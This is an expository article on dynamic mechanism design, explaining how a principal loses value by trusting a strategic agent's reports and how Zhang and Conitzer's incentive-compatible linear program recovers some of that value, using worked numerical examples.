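# Planning on a strategic agent's reports: what is lost by assuming they are truthful, and how much incentive-aware planning recovers

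## A planner who relies on someone else's reports

Dynamic mechanism design, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how to make a series of decisions when the relevant information is held by people with interests of their own. In the simplest case, a *principal* chooses the actions, and an *agent* observes the state of the world and reports it to her. The agent also cares which actions she takes, so if she plans as though its reports were true, it can steer her by misreporting. If she instead accounts for the agent's interests in her plan, she keeps some of the value she would otherwise lose, but the plan becomes harder to compute and longer to write down.

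Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, introduce the problem with a company that sets up a research group to develop technology for a product due in five years. The company cannot easily monitor research, so it manages the group based on an annual report of whether progress was satisfactory and whether the group needs an intern, a full-time employee or nobody. A natural policy is to raise the group's pay when it reports satisfactory progress, cut its pay when it reports unsatisfactory progress, and allow hiring only in the second case, when the group needs more people.

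Suppose the group doesn't care about the product and wants as much pay as it can get over the five years. Then it reports satisfactory progress every year, whatever has happened. The company overpays, and a group in trouble never gets the people who might have rescued the project.

The company might respond by promising a large bonus if the product succeeds. A struggling group then has a reason to admit that it is struggling, because the admission brings new staff, who make the bonus more likely. But a thriving group may also report trouble it does not have, because more staff always mean more progress and the company pays to hire them.

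The company could also allow only an intern after a bad report, and let the group offer the intern a permanent job if the next report shows improvement. But a group that wants a permanent hire would then have a reason to report a bad year followed by a better one, whether or not that is what happened. Or the company could allow interns every year and permanent staff never. Groups would then gain nothing by lying about headcount, but hiring would no longer depend on need. The company could also cut pay for a while whenever a new member joins. As Zhang and Conitzer remark, these rules all make intuitive sense, but it is unclear which combination is best, how large the pay cut should be, or whether a quite different set of rules would work better.

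### The model

To answer such questions in general, Zhang and Conitzer describe the situation with a handful of objects:

- The *horizon* T is the number of periods in which the principal takes an action. For the company, T = 5.
- The *state* s is whatever the decision depends on in the current period, such as the group's real progress and its real need for staff. It comes from a finite set S.
- The *action* a is what the principal does in that period, such as a pay level together with a headcount. It comes from a finite set A.
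- The *transition probability* Pₜ(s, a, s′) is the chance that the next state is s′ if the principal takes action a in state s in period t. A separate distribution P₀ gives the chances of each initial state.
- The *valuation functions* vₜᴾ(s, a) and vₜᴬ(s, a) give the value to the principal and to the agent of action a in state s in period t.

The two valuation functions may coincide, conflict or be unrelated, and the actions may influence later states in any way. This is what "unstructured" means in this literature. The principal knows every item on the list, including what the agent wants, and only the state is hidden from her.

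A *history* is the sequence of reported states and actions so far. A plan maps each history and current report to a probability distribution over actions. It may also include payments between the two parties, and Zhang and Conitzer treat the problem both with and without them. Without payments, the principal can reward or punish the agent only through the actions she takes.

### Planning when the reports are true

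If the agent always told the truth, the principal would face a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a planning problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The mathematician Richard Bellman worked out the method for solving such problems in the 1950s. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) describes a system whose state is a set of quantities and a planner who must make decisions about it at certain times. *A Markovian decision process* (Bellman, 1957) grew out of a practical question about when to replace equipment, and Ronald Howard's 1960 book, *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, developed the subject further.

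The method, *backward induction*, starts at the end. In the last period there is no future to think about, so the principal picks the action with the highest immediate value in each state. This tells her what each state is worth on entering the last period. She then moves back one period and picks, in each state, the action with the highest sum of immediate value and expected value of the state it leads to. She repeats this until she reaches the first period. Writing Vₜ(s) for the most she can expect from period t onwards when the state is s, the rule is

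Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ vₜᴾ(s, a) + Σₛ′ Pₜ(s, a, s′) · Vₜ₊₁(s′) ],

with Vₜ₊₁ equal to zero after the last period.

A simplified version of the company example, with invented numbers, illustrates the rule. It covers two years, each either good or bad for the research. In each year, the company either keeps the group at its present size or expands it.

| State and action | Company's value that year | Chance that the next year is good |
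|---|---|---|
| Good year, hold | 4 | 0.5 |
| Good year, expand | 3 | 0.9 |
| Bad year, hold | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bad year, expand | 1 | 0.6 |

In the second year, the company should hold if the year is good (4 against 3) and expand if it is bad (1 against 0). A good second year is therefore worth 4 and a bad one 1. In a good first year, holding yields 4 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5 over the two years, while expanding yields 3 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.7. So the company should expand, even though holding yields more that year. In a bad first year, expanding is also better, 3.8 against 1.6.

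The resulting policy depends only on the date and the current state, not on how the state came about. The University of Washington's lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* define a state in an MDP as a sufficient statistic for predicting the future, which means that given the state, the future is independent of the past. Two histories that end in the same state in the same period therefore leave the principal with the same remaining problem and the same best actions. Ignoring the history also keeps the computation small, because the work grows in proportion to the number of periods, whereas the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

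One step of this argument fails when the agent is strategic. The state that enters the formula is now a report, and the agent chooses the report based on how the formula will use it. This does no harm if the planner and the agent have identical valuations and the agent looks ahead over the whole horizon. Zhang and Conitzer note that with a shared valuation function, their problem reduces to the ordinary MDP.

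### Commitment

Before the first period, the principal announces and commits to a plan that prescribes an action for every possible history and report, so the agent knows the plan from the start. In each period the agent observes the state and sends a report, true or false, and the principal takes the prescribed action. Then the state changes and the next period begins. The agent reports only the current state because the principal remembers the earlier reports, as Zhang and Conitzer point out in the conference version of their paper. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower responds.

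The standard theory assumes that the principal can commit to keeping her promises, which is a strong assumption. A company that promises help to any group that admits a bad year will be tempted, once it has the admission, to cut the group's pay instead. A group that foresees this will admit nothing. *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, a survey by Bergemann and Välimäki (2017), assumes full commitment throughout and notes that when the agent has private information, a series of short-term contracts cannot replicate the best long-term one. Research on principals who cannot commit is a separate literature with different models. The results on incentive-aware planning therefore apply best where a contract, a statute or software holds the principal to her promises.

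### Incentive compatibility and the revelation principle

A *reporting strategy* tells the agent what to report in each state after each history. It can be elaborate. The agent may, for instance, lie in year one at some cost to itself in order to be in a better position in year three. A plan is *incentive compatible* if no reporting strategy gives the agent more than honesty does:

U(truth) ≥ U(r) for every reporting strategy r,

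where U is the agent's expected total value over the whole horizon. The idea goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In his version of 1972, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), honesty had to be best for each participant whatever the others did. With a single agent there are no others, and the plain comparison above is enough.

The two-year policy from the table fails this test. Suppose the group cares only about expansions and gains 1 from each, in good years and bad. The company expands in the first year whatever the group reports. In the second year it expands only on a bad report, so the group always sends one. After a good first year, the company's expected total is therefore 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.8, instead of the 6.7 it had counted on.

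The company could try a scheme that expects lies and discounts them, or one that asks for something other than the state. The number of possible schemes is enormous, but the *revelation principle* lets the company consider only incentive-compatible plans that ask for the state. Whatever the principal can achieve with any scheme, given that the agent responds in its own interest, she can also achieve with one of these plans.

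Under any scheme, the agent has a best strategy, which may include lying. The planner can build a new plan that asks for the true state, computes the message the agent would have sent under the old scheme, and takes the action the old scheme would have taken in response. An agent that reports honestly to the new plan gets exactly what its best strategy got it before. If it could do better by lying to the new plan, it could also have done better under the old scheme by sending different messages, so its strategy there would not have been the best one. As Myerson (2007) says in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, in a rational equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

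In the example, the group's best lie is to report a bad second year every time. Simulating that lie inside the plan produces a new plan that expands in both years regardless of the report. The new plan is incentive compatible, but it is worth 5.8, the same as the old plan against the lying group. The principle therefore recovers nothing by itself, but it lets the company search only incentive-compatible plans for the best one. Here the group values an expansion equally in both states, so it would have a reason to lie if the chance of expansion differed between the two second-year reports. The second-year action must therefore ignore the report. The best such plan for the company is to expand in the first year and hold in the second, which after a good first year is worth 3 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.6. The company gets nearly all of the 6.7 by ignoring the second report. In richer problems the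 best plan usually makes some use of the reports, and finding it takes a linear program.

The inequality allows ties, so a plan may rely on an indifferent agent to tell the truth. The Academy's paper similarly notes that, for mechanisms in general, the principle guarantees one good equilibrium but does not rule out bad ones. The argument also assumes that the agent can make any false report without effort or penalty. When some lies are impossible, or require effort or bring a penalty, it holds only under further conditions.

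Researchers usually cite Roger Myerson's work of the 1980s to support extending the revelation principle from one period to many. In *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) showed that this extension can fail when several players have both private information and hidden actions. The failure occurs under *sequential equilibrium*, a standard that requires sensible behaviour even after events that should never have happened. But they also proved that the principle holds whenever there is only one agent, which covers the company and its research group.

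### Where the question comes from

Bellman and Howard developed methods for planning in any finite MDP whose state the planner can see. Economists studied problems where the state is hidden. In 1984, David Baron and David Besanko derived an optimal way to regulate a natural monopoly over two periods. Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, analysed games of many stages in which a central mediator collects reports and no player expects to gain by manipulating their reports.

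Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, brought much of the later work under one theory. They assume that the parties can pay each other, that payments simply add to or subtract from the value each party gets otherwise, and that what an agent learns in each period is a single number from a continuous range. From these assumptions they derive a formula for how an agent's expected payoff must vary with its information in any incentive-compatible mechanism. The formula lets them rewrite the principal's objective as a "virtual surplus", roughly the total value created minus the part she must leave to the agents because of what they know. Maximising it is again an MDP, which the standard methods solve, but the solution takes only some of the incentive constraints into account and may violate the rest. They call the conditions under which this approach succeeds "fairly stringent",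 and explain that researchers had kept to relatively specific settings so that they could solve the problems. The company's problem does not fit the theory's assumptions, because its state combines progress with staffing needs and there is no reason why it should reduce to one number.

In 2002, Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity of Mechanism Design* proposed *automated mechanism design*, in which a computer designs a mechanism for each setting from its particular valuations and probabilities. The setting needs no convenient structure, but the computer must solve a new optimisation problem each time. They showed that without payments the problem is NP-complete if the mechanism must be deterministic, so no efficient general algorithm for it is known, and that it is tractable if the mechanism may randomise. But their mechanisms collected reports only once and then chose an outcome.

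Before 2021 there was no general method for unstructured environments with repeated interaction. Zhang and Conitzer write that the existing automated methods all dealt with one-time interactions. The closest precedent they discuss is a linear program by Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues for selling one item in each period, in which the seller's choices cannot affect what the buyer will want later. By contrast, the staff the company allows this year change the progress the group can make next year. *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (2024) still described the automated approach to dynamic problems as relatively underexplored.

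## What the truthful-report plan computes and how the agent exploits it

Backward induction gives the principal a policy πₜ(s) that specifies an action for every period and state. If she applies this policy to whatever state the agent reports, she is using the *truthful-report plan*, which Zhang and Conitzer call the naive mechanism. The calculation uses her valuations but not the agent's, so two agents with opposite preferences would face the same plan. She expects the plan to achieve the *truthful benchmark*, which is its value to her if every report is true.

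### A one-period example

A small example, with invented numbers, has one period, two equally likely states and two actions.

| State | Principal's value of a₁ | Principal's value of a₂ | Agent's value of a₁ | Agent's value of a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| s₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The principal takes a₁ when the report is s₁ and a₂ when it is s₂. With true reports she would earn 1 in either state, so the truthful benchmark is 1.0. But the agent wants a₁ in both states, so it always reports s₁. The principal then always takes a₁ and earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

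She would have done better to ignore the reports and always take a₂, which earns her ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 1 = 0.8. Her action doesn't depend on the state under either plan, but under the truthful-report plan the agent chooses it, and chooses the action that is worse for her.

The loss can be much larger when the states are not equally likely. Let q be the chance of s₁. The benchmark is still 1, but the truthful-report plan now earns only q, while always taking a₂ earns 0.6q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.4q. If q = 0.01, the plan earns 0.01 and always taking a₂ earns 0.996, so the principal loses 99% of the benchmark by trying to respond to a state that rarely occurs. The plan earns more than always taking a₂ only when q exceeds 5/7, and always taking a₁ would then earn just as much as the plan without any reports.

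### The agent's planning problem

With a single period, the agent in state s simply chooses the report s′ that maximises vᴬ(s, π(s′)). With several periods it has to plan too, because the action it obtains today affects tomorrow's state. Write Wₜ(s) for the most the agent can get from period t onwards when the true state is s. Against the truthful-report plan,

Wₜ(s) = maxₛ′ [ vₜᴬ(s, πₜ(s′)) + Σₛ″ Pₜ(s, πₜ(s′), s″) · Wₜ₊₁(s″) ],

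with Wₜ₊₁ equal to zero after the last period.

This is the principal's formula with her valuations replaced by the agent's and the choice of action replaced by a choice of report. The falsely reported state s′ enters only through the action πₜ(s′). The agent's value and the next state both depend on the true state s, because a lie changes the principal's action but not the current state.

The agent's best-response problem is therefore itself an MDP, which the agent can solve by backward induction. This depends on the principal's commitment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, examines the common shortcut of treating the other party as part of the environment, which is exact when that party's behaviour is fixed and fails when that party is learning at the same time. If the company kept revising its policy without having announced how, the research group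 could not calculate its best reports this way.

Work on robust reinforcement learning arrived at the same construction by studying attackers who falsify the observations of a trained controller. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the most damaging attack on a fixed policy solves a Bellman equation in which the attacker chooses the false states. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) merges the policy and the environment into a new MDP whose actions are the reported states, and solves that MDP to find the strongest attack instead of relying on heuristics. The main difference is that the attacker only wants to do harm, whereas the agent here has aims of its own.

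Exploiting the truthful-report plan is no harder than computing it, so a long horizon does not protect the principal. Because the policy depends only on the period and the current report, the agent has the same number of states to consider as the principal did, and at most as many actions to compare in each.

A plan that keeps a record of the past makes the agent's problem larger. For instance, under the company's rule for turning interns into permanent staff, the group must consider both its real progress and last year's report, because a report of improvement brings a permanent job only after a bad report. In general, the state of the agent's problem is the true state together with whatever the plan records, which can be as much as the whole history of reports and actions.

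*Partially Observed, Multi-objective Markov Games* (2014) contains a more general version of this result. A follower who knows the leader's policy can base its best response on its own state and its beliefs about what the leader has on record. Here the agent knows the record, since it consists of reports the agent sent and actions it saw.

### A policy fed by free reports is a menu

Two reports that lead to the same action are interchangeable for an agent facing the truthful-report plan. All that matters to it in period t is the set of actions that the policy assigns to some state,

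Mₜ = { πₜ(s′) : s′ in S }.

Since the agent faces no penalty for false reports, it can obtain any action in Mₜ, and only those actions, whatever the true state is. The principal's rule was meant to match actions to states, but it works as a menu from which a strategic agent can choose.

In the one-period example the menu is {a₁, a₂}. The principal included a₁ because it is her best action in s₁, but the agent can then get it in s₂ as well. A rare state can greatly reduce the principal's value in this way, because an action that is best for her in even one state becomes available to the agent in all of them. In the first year of the two-year company example, by contrast, the company expands the group whatever it reports, so the menu has one item and the report makes no difference. The whole fall in the company's value from 6.7 to 5.8 comes from the second year, when both actions are on the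 menu.

If every action is on the menu in every period, the agent's equation becomes that of an ordinary MDP with the agent's valuations as rewards. The outcome is the same as if the principal had let the agent choose the actions.

Economists call the link between truthfulness and menus the *taxation principle*. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2014) states that, for a seller and a buyer, a mechanism is truthful if and only if there is a menu of allocations and prices from which each type of buyer gets the pair it likes best. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) reports that Soviet control theorists developed a parallel idea, which they called the fair play principle. In 1985, Burkov and Enaleev proved that honesty is a dominant strategy for every participant if and only if each receives its favourite item from a set that its own message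 cannot alter. To prove that such a set must exist, they built it from the plans that a participant can reach by changing its message, and Mₜ is built the same way.

For a single period, a policy is incentive compatible exactly when the action it assigns in each state is the one the agent would pick from the menu. In the example, the two actions match in s₁ but differ in s₂, so the plan is not incentive compatible.

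The economic literature on delegation also studies letting an informed party choose from a restricted set. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, traces that literature to Bengt Holmström's work. In it, the principal chooses the set with the agent's preferences in mind. A principal who uses the truthful-report plan also delegates, but the set she offers is a by-product of her own preferences.

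The model in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) can be used to calculate what a better menu is worth. A headquarters sets the capacity of a new product line, but only a regional manager knows the local conditions. A simplified version leaves out uncertainty about demand and represents local conditions as a number θ, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The headquarters' ideal capacity is θ, the manager's is θ + μ, and each side's loss is the squared distance between the chosen capacity and its ideal.

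If the headquarters builds whatever capacity the manager reports, the manager can choose any capacity from 0 to 1. The manager reports θ + μ, or 1 where that would exceed 1, and the headquarters' expected loss is μ² − ⅔μ³. Jain and Roy show that, among rules without payments or randomisation, the best one for μ up to ½ lets the manager choose any capacity up to 1 − μ, which reduces the loss to μ² − 4⁄3 μ³. For larger μ, the best rule is to ignore the report and build ½, for a loss of 1/12.

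When μ is 0.1, the cap hardly changes the loss, which is about 0.0093 without it and 0.0087 with it. A manager who wants slightly more capacity exaggerates slightly, and small errors cause little loss. But once μ reaches about 0.33, taking the reports at face value is worse than ignoring them, and at ½ the loss is twice as large as from ignoring them. The one-period example has no range where lying does so little harm, because the only possible lie replaces one action with a quite different one.

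### When misreporting costs the principal something

In a single period, the principal loses value only if, in some state that can occur, the agent picks an item from the menu that is worth less to her than the one she intended. The agent's preferences can differ from hers without causing such a loss. Suppose the agent in the example valued a₁ at 10 and a₂ at 9 in s₁, and a₁ at 0 and a₂ at 0.1 in s₂. These values are very different from the principal's, but the agent would still rank the two actions as she does in each state, so it would tell the truth. Or suppose there were a third action that the agent valued at 5 in both states and the principal at −1. She would never take it, so it would not be on the menu and the agent could not get it by lying.

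With several periods, it is no longer enough for truthful reporting that the agent and the principal rank each period's actions in the same way. The agent may accept a worse action today to reach a state that it prefers and the principal doesn't.

An agent whose valuations are the exact opposite of the principal's does the most harm. In the example, it would report s₂ in s₁ and s₁ in s₂, and the principal would earn ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0 = 0.3. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the optimal MDP policy earns nothing against an attacker who falsifies its observations, while a policy that acts at random earns something. Against such an opponent, the principal loses nothing by ignoring the reports, as Zhang and Conitzer observe in one of their proofs. The agent could send reports unrelated to the true state, which would leave her no better off than acting without them. Since it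 chooses the reports that are worst for her, using them can't earn her more than ignoring them.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the loss that an attacker can cause to a given policy. It is at most a constant times the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities in a true state and in a false one that the attacker could substitute for it. A menu with one item makes this difference zero, so the policy loses nothing. For most other policies the bound is too loose to be very useful. If the policy discounts each further period by 1 per cent, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest possible reward, but the best and worst possible totals differ by only 200 times that reward. The bound is then informative only if the action probabilities differ by no more than about one percentage point.

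If the agent in the example valued both actions equally, every report would be a best response, and the principal could earn anything from 0.3 to 1.0. Novikov describes two ways of dealing with such ties. The usual one in the Russian tradition is the "benevolence hypothesis", which assumes that an indifferent agent does what is best for the principal. The cautious alternative assumes that the agent picks whichever best response is worst for the principal. The choice between them matters little when the principal can pay for the behaviour she wants, because arbitrarily small bonuses break the ties in her favour.

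A *patient agent*, one that maximises its total value over all remaining periods, causes no loss if its valuations are identical to the principal's. The proof is by backward induction. In the last period, the policy assigns each state the action with the highest value, and the agent can get that action by telling the truth. Nothing else on the menu is worth more to it, so W and V are equal. If they are equal in period t + 1, then in period t the agent maximises the same expression as the principal did, but can choose only from the menu. The principal's best action for the true state is on the menu, under the honest report, so W and V are equal in period t too. Repeating this step extends the equality back to the first period.

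Honesty is therefore always a best response. Some lies may give the agent just as much, but they don't reduce the principal's total, because it is the same as the agent's. The argument needs no assumption about ties, and it still works if the agent's valuations are a positive multiple of the principal's. In *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*, Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) note a counterpart for the reverse arrangement, in which the informed party commits to a way of signalling and the other party acts. If the two parties' objectives are completely aligned, the informed party should reveal the truth.

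The argument holds only if the agent weighs the future as the principal does. An agent that shares her valuations but considers only the current period may lie to get a slightly better action now, even though this leads to a worse state later.

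## Building the agent's incentives into the plan as a linear program

The revelation principle lets the principal confine her search to incentive-compatible plans. Zhang and Conitzer search these plans with a *linear program*, a problem in which the quantity to maximise is a weighted sum of the unknowns and each constraint is a limit on such a sum. Efficient methods exist for solving linear programs, so the hard part is writing the principal's problem as one.

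The most obvious choice of unknowns, the probabilities π(h, s, a) with which the plan takes action a after history h and report s, makes the program nonlinear. The chance that the company reaches a particular situation in year three depends on the plan's action probabilities in year one multiplied by those in year two, so the company's expected total contains products of unknowns.

### Whole histories as unknowns

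Zhang and Conitzer avoid these products by treating the probability of an entire course of events as a single unknown. Their program has five kinds of unknowns, and all of them use the probabilities that arise when the agent reports honestly.

| Unknown | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x(h, s, a) | Probability that history h occurs, the state is then s, and the principal takes action a |
| z(h, s) | Probability that history h occurs and the state is then s |
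| y(h, s) | Payment from the agent to the principal after h and s, times z(h, s) |
| u(h, s) | Agent's expected value from this point on if it is honest, times z(h, s) |
| u(h, s, s′) | Agent's expected value from this point on if the true state is s and it reports s′ now but is honest afterwards, times z(h, s′) |

After solving the program, the principal recovers the plan by division. The probability of action a after h and s is x(h, s, a) / z(h, s), and the payment is y(h, s) / z(h, s). If z(h, s) is zero, then h contains an action that the plan never takes at that point, so the principal will never face this situation and the plan can prescribe anything there.

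In the formulas below, t is the current period, so h covers the t − 1 periods before it. The program maximises the principal's expected total,

Σ₍ₕ,ₛ₎ [ Σₐ vₜᴾ(s, a) · x(h, s, a) + y(h, s) ],

where the outer sum runs over all histories and states that an honest agent could produce. Each x already contains the full probability of reaching that point, so the total is a plain weighted sum.

The *flow constraints* make the unknowns behave like probabilities:

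- z(h, s) = Σₐ x(h, s, a). Whenever the principal reaches a situation, she takes exactly one action.
- z(∅, s) = P₀(s). Before anything has happened, each state has its initial probability.
- z(h + (s, a), s′) = P̂ₜ(s, a, s′) · x(h, s, a). The probability of taking an action divides among the states that can follow it.

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty history, and h + (s, a) is h followed by the report s and action a. P̂ equals the transition probability P except where P is zero, a case that matters only after false reports and comes up below. The x values must also be zero or more.

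The two-year company example shows how the constraints work. Suppose the first year is good with probability ½ and the company then expands the group for certain, so x(∅, good, expand) = 0.5. After an expansion in a good year, the next year is good with probability 0.9, which makes z equal to 0.45 for a good second year and 0.05 for a bad one. If the company instead expanded with probability 0.4, x would be 0.2 and the two z values would be 0.18 and 0.02. The plan determines how often the company expands after a good first year, but it cannot change the 9:1 ratio of good to bad second years that follow.

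### Making honesty the best report

The program next needs the agent's value from honesty and its value from lying. For an honest agent, the value is a sum like the principal's objective, but with the agent's valuations and with payments subtracted:

u(h, s) = Σ₍ₕ′,ₛ′₎ [ Σₐ vᴬ(s′, a) · x(h′, s′, a) − y(h′, s′) ].

The outer sum covers the present situation (h, s) and everything that can follow from it, with vᴬ taken for the period in question.

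For an agent in state s that reports s′ this once, the value is

u(h, s, s′) = Σₐ vₜᴬ(s, a) · x(h, s′, a) − y(h, s′) + Σₐ,ₛ″ [ Pₜ(s, a, s″) / P̂ₜ(s′, a, s″) ] · u(h + (s′, a), s″).

An agent that reports s′ when the true state is s gets the action and payment meant for s′, but it values the action according to s. The next state s″ also follows from s, while the principal's record now contains s′. The unknown u(h + (s′, a), s″) includes the probability that s″ follows s′, so the fraction in the last term replaces that probability with the probability that s″ follows s.

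The *incentive constraint* then requires, for every history and every pair of states,

u(h, s) ≥ [ P̂ₜ₋₁(sₚ, aₚ, s) / P̂ₜ₋₁(sₚ, aₚ, s′) ] · u(h, s, s′),

where sₚ and aₚ are the last report and action in h. In the first period, the initial probabilities take the place of the transition probabilities. In words, telling the truth now must be worth at least as much to the agent as telling any one lie now and being honest later.

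The fraction puts the two sides on the same scale. The value of honesty is multiplied by z(h, s), and the value of the lie by z(h, s′). Dividing by these factors would make the program nonlinear, because they are unknowns. But their ratio depends only on the transition probabilities, as in the company example, and the principal knows those before she starts.

In that example, the group gains 1 from every expansion. Let h be a good first year in which the company expanded. For a group in a good second year, the constraint is

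x(h, good, expand) ≥ 9 · x(h, bad, expand),

and for a group in a bad second year it is

x(h, bad, expand) ≥ (1/9) · x(h, good, expand).

Both can hold only if the first quantity is exactly nine times the second. Since the good year is nine times as likely, the company must expand with the same probability after either report.

### Why single lies are enough

Each of these constraints compares honesty with a single lie, but the agent's strategy can combine many lies. With two states, two actions and three periods, there are 42 combinations of a history and a current state. The agent chooses one of two reports for each combination, which gives 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible strategies. The program ensures that none of them beats honesty with just 42 constraints, one for each possible single lie.

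The proof works backwards from the last period. A lie in that period can't be followed by another, so the constraint for a single lie makes honesty at least as good there, whatever the agent reported before. An agent that plans to lie in each of the last two periods therefore loses nothing by dropping the second lie. That leaves a single lie in the second-to-last period, and the constraint for that period makes honesty at least as good as that lie. Zhang and Conitzer repeat this step to remove the remaining lies, working back to the first period.

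The argument covers lies that hurt the agent at first but benefit it later. Suppose the research group accepts a loss in year one by understating its progress, because this will bring more staff in year three. The value of the year-one lie includes all its later effects, so the year-one constraint accounts for the extra staff. If the group must also lie in year three to get the staff, the year-three constraint ensures that the second lie won't be worth telling when the time comes.

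Game theorists call this type of result the one-shot deviation principle. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves a version for agents that also receive private signals and choose private actions. If such an agent can never gain by changing its report and action in a single period, it also can't gain by changing them over several periods.

### Reports that contradict each other

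The backward argument requires honesty to be the best choice even for an agent that has lied before. According to *Dynamic Reward Design* (2025), the economics literature typically requires only that an agent with an honest past wants to stay honest, and in the model studied there, this is enough to make former liars honest too.

Much the same is true in Zhang and Conitzer's model, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent has lied and is now in state s, and the principal has the record h. The agent's prospects are the same as those of an honest agent in state s with the same record, so if honesty is best for the honest agent, it is also best for the agent that lied.

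This comparison fails when no honest agent could have that record and be in that state. Suppose a finished technology stays finished, and a group falsely reports in year two that it has finished. In year three the work is still incomplete. An honest group never reports "finished" and then "unfinished", so with the ordinary transition probabilities, z would be zero for this sequence. The scaled value u would also be zero, however much the group stood to gain under the plan from year three on. The program would therefore undercount the gain from the year-two lie and might accept a plan that encourages it.

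Zhang and Conitzer therefore give every impossible transition a *phantom probability* of 1. P̂ differs from P only in these values. The sequence "finished, unfinished" now has a positive weight, so the program can calculate what the group would get after it. Any positive number would work, because it cancels in the fractions in the incentive constraints. The phantom probabilities do not affect the principal's objective or the honest agent's value, since those sums include only what can really happen.

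A company could not replace the incentive constraint by threatening to punish any group whose reports contradict each other. A group that had lied in year two would avoid the punishment by falsely reporting "finished" again in year three, and it would keep the benefit of the first lie. The constraint requires the plan to give the group at least as much for truthfully reporting "unfinished" as for any other report it could send. The program can then count everything the group could gain from the year-two lie, including by lying again.

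The requirement does not reduce the principal's payoff, because an honest group never reaches this point, and the plan can give a group that has already lied what it would have got from its best further lie.

### Solving the one-period example

In the one-period example, the two states are equally likely and the agent always wants a₁. There is no history, so the program has only four probabilities to choose. The principal maximises

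x(s₁, a₁) + 0.6 · x(s₁, a₂) + x(s₂, a₂),

and the two probabilities for each state must add up to ½. The agent values a₁ at 1 and a₂ at 0, so its value from honesty in s₁ is x(s₁, a₁) and its value from lying is x(s₂, a₁). The incentive constraints are

x(s₁, a₁) ≥ x(s₂, a₁) and x(s₂, a₁) ≥ x(s₁, a₁).

The principal must therefore take a₁ with the same probability after both reports. If this probability is p, she earns

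½ × [p + 0.6 × (1 − p)] + ½ × (1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.3p.

The best choice is p = 0, which means always taking a₂, and it earns 0.8. The plan that assumes truthful reports earned 0.5 against this agent and would have earned 1.0 if the reports had been true, so the incentive-aware plan recovers 0.3 of the 0.5 lost.

Here the best plan ignores the reports, because the agent's preferences are the same in both states and the principal has no way to tell the states apart. Now suppose she has a third action, a₃, which is worth nothing to her in either state. The agent values it at 0 in s₁ and at −3 in s₂. The truthful-report plan would never use a₃, but the incentive-aware plan uses it to deter the agent from reporting s₁ when the state is s₂. After a report of s₁, the principal takes a₁ with probability ¾ and a₃ with probability ¼. After a report of s₂, she takes a₂.

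An agent in s₁ gets ¾ by telling the truth and 0 by lying. An agent in s₂ gets 0 by telling the truth and ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 3 = 0 by lying, so it has no reason to lie. The principal earns ½ × ¾ + ½ × 1 = 0.875, the most that any incentive-compatible plan can achieve. If she could not randomise, her best plan would again be to always take a₂, which earns 0.8. She can avoid relying on the agent's indifference in s₂ by raising the probability of a₃ to 0.26. Honesty is then strictly better for the agent in both states, and she still earns 0.87.

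### The size of the program

The program needs separate variables for every history, and the number of histories multiplies with each period. Zhang and Conitzer show that the variables and constraints each number on the order of |S|ᵀ⁺¹|A|ᵀ, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

| States | Actions | Periods | \|S\|ᵀ⁺¹\|A\|ᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 2,097,152 |
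| 10 | 10 | 2 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 10,000,000 |

These figures show how the program grows and are not exact counts. Each additional period multiplies the size by |S| · |A|, which is 4 in the smallest case and 100 with ten states and ten actions. The truthful-report plan needs only one action for each state and period, so with two states it has 10 entries for five periods and 20 for ten.

For a fixed number of periods, the linear program's size and the time needed to find the best plan are both polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. The method therefore suits problems with many states and few periods better than the reverse. Zhang and Conitzer also prove that the difficulty with long horizons is not specific to this linear program.

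### Payments and discounting

Payments give the principal another way to separate the states. In the one-period example, suppose she can charge the agent for a₁ but must leave it with at least zero utility in each state. She charges 1 for a₁ and nothing for a₂. The agent values a₁ at 1, so it is indifferent between the two actions and has no reason to lie. She can now take her preferred actions, a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. If a unit of payment is worth as much to her as a unit of value from her actions, she earns ½ × (1 + 1) + ½ × 1 = 1.5.

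Charging can help even if the principal gains nothing from the payments. Zhang and Conitzer let her value a unit of payment at any number c by replacing y(h, s) with c · y(h, s) in the objective. If she doesn't care about payments, as when she rewards the agent with what they call "brownie points", then c = 0, and charging for a₁ in the example earns her 1.0, the full truthful benchmark. If the agent's payment is useless work and she regrets the waste, c is negative. Charging for a₁ is still worthwhile in the example as long as each unit of waste lowers her utility by less than 0.4. Beyond that, she does better by always taking a₂.

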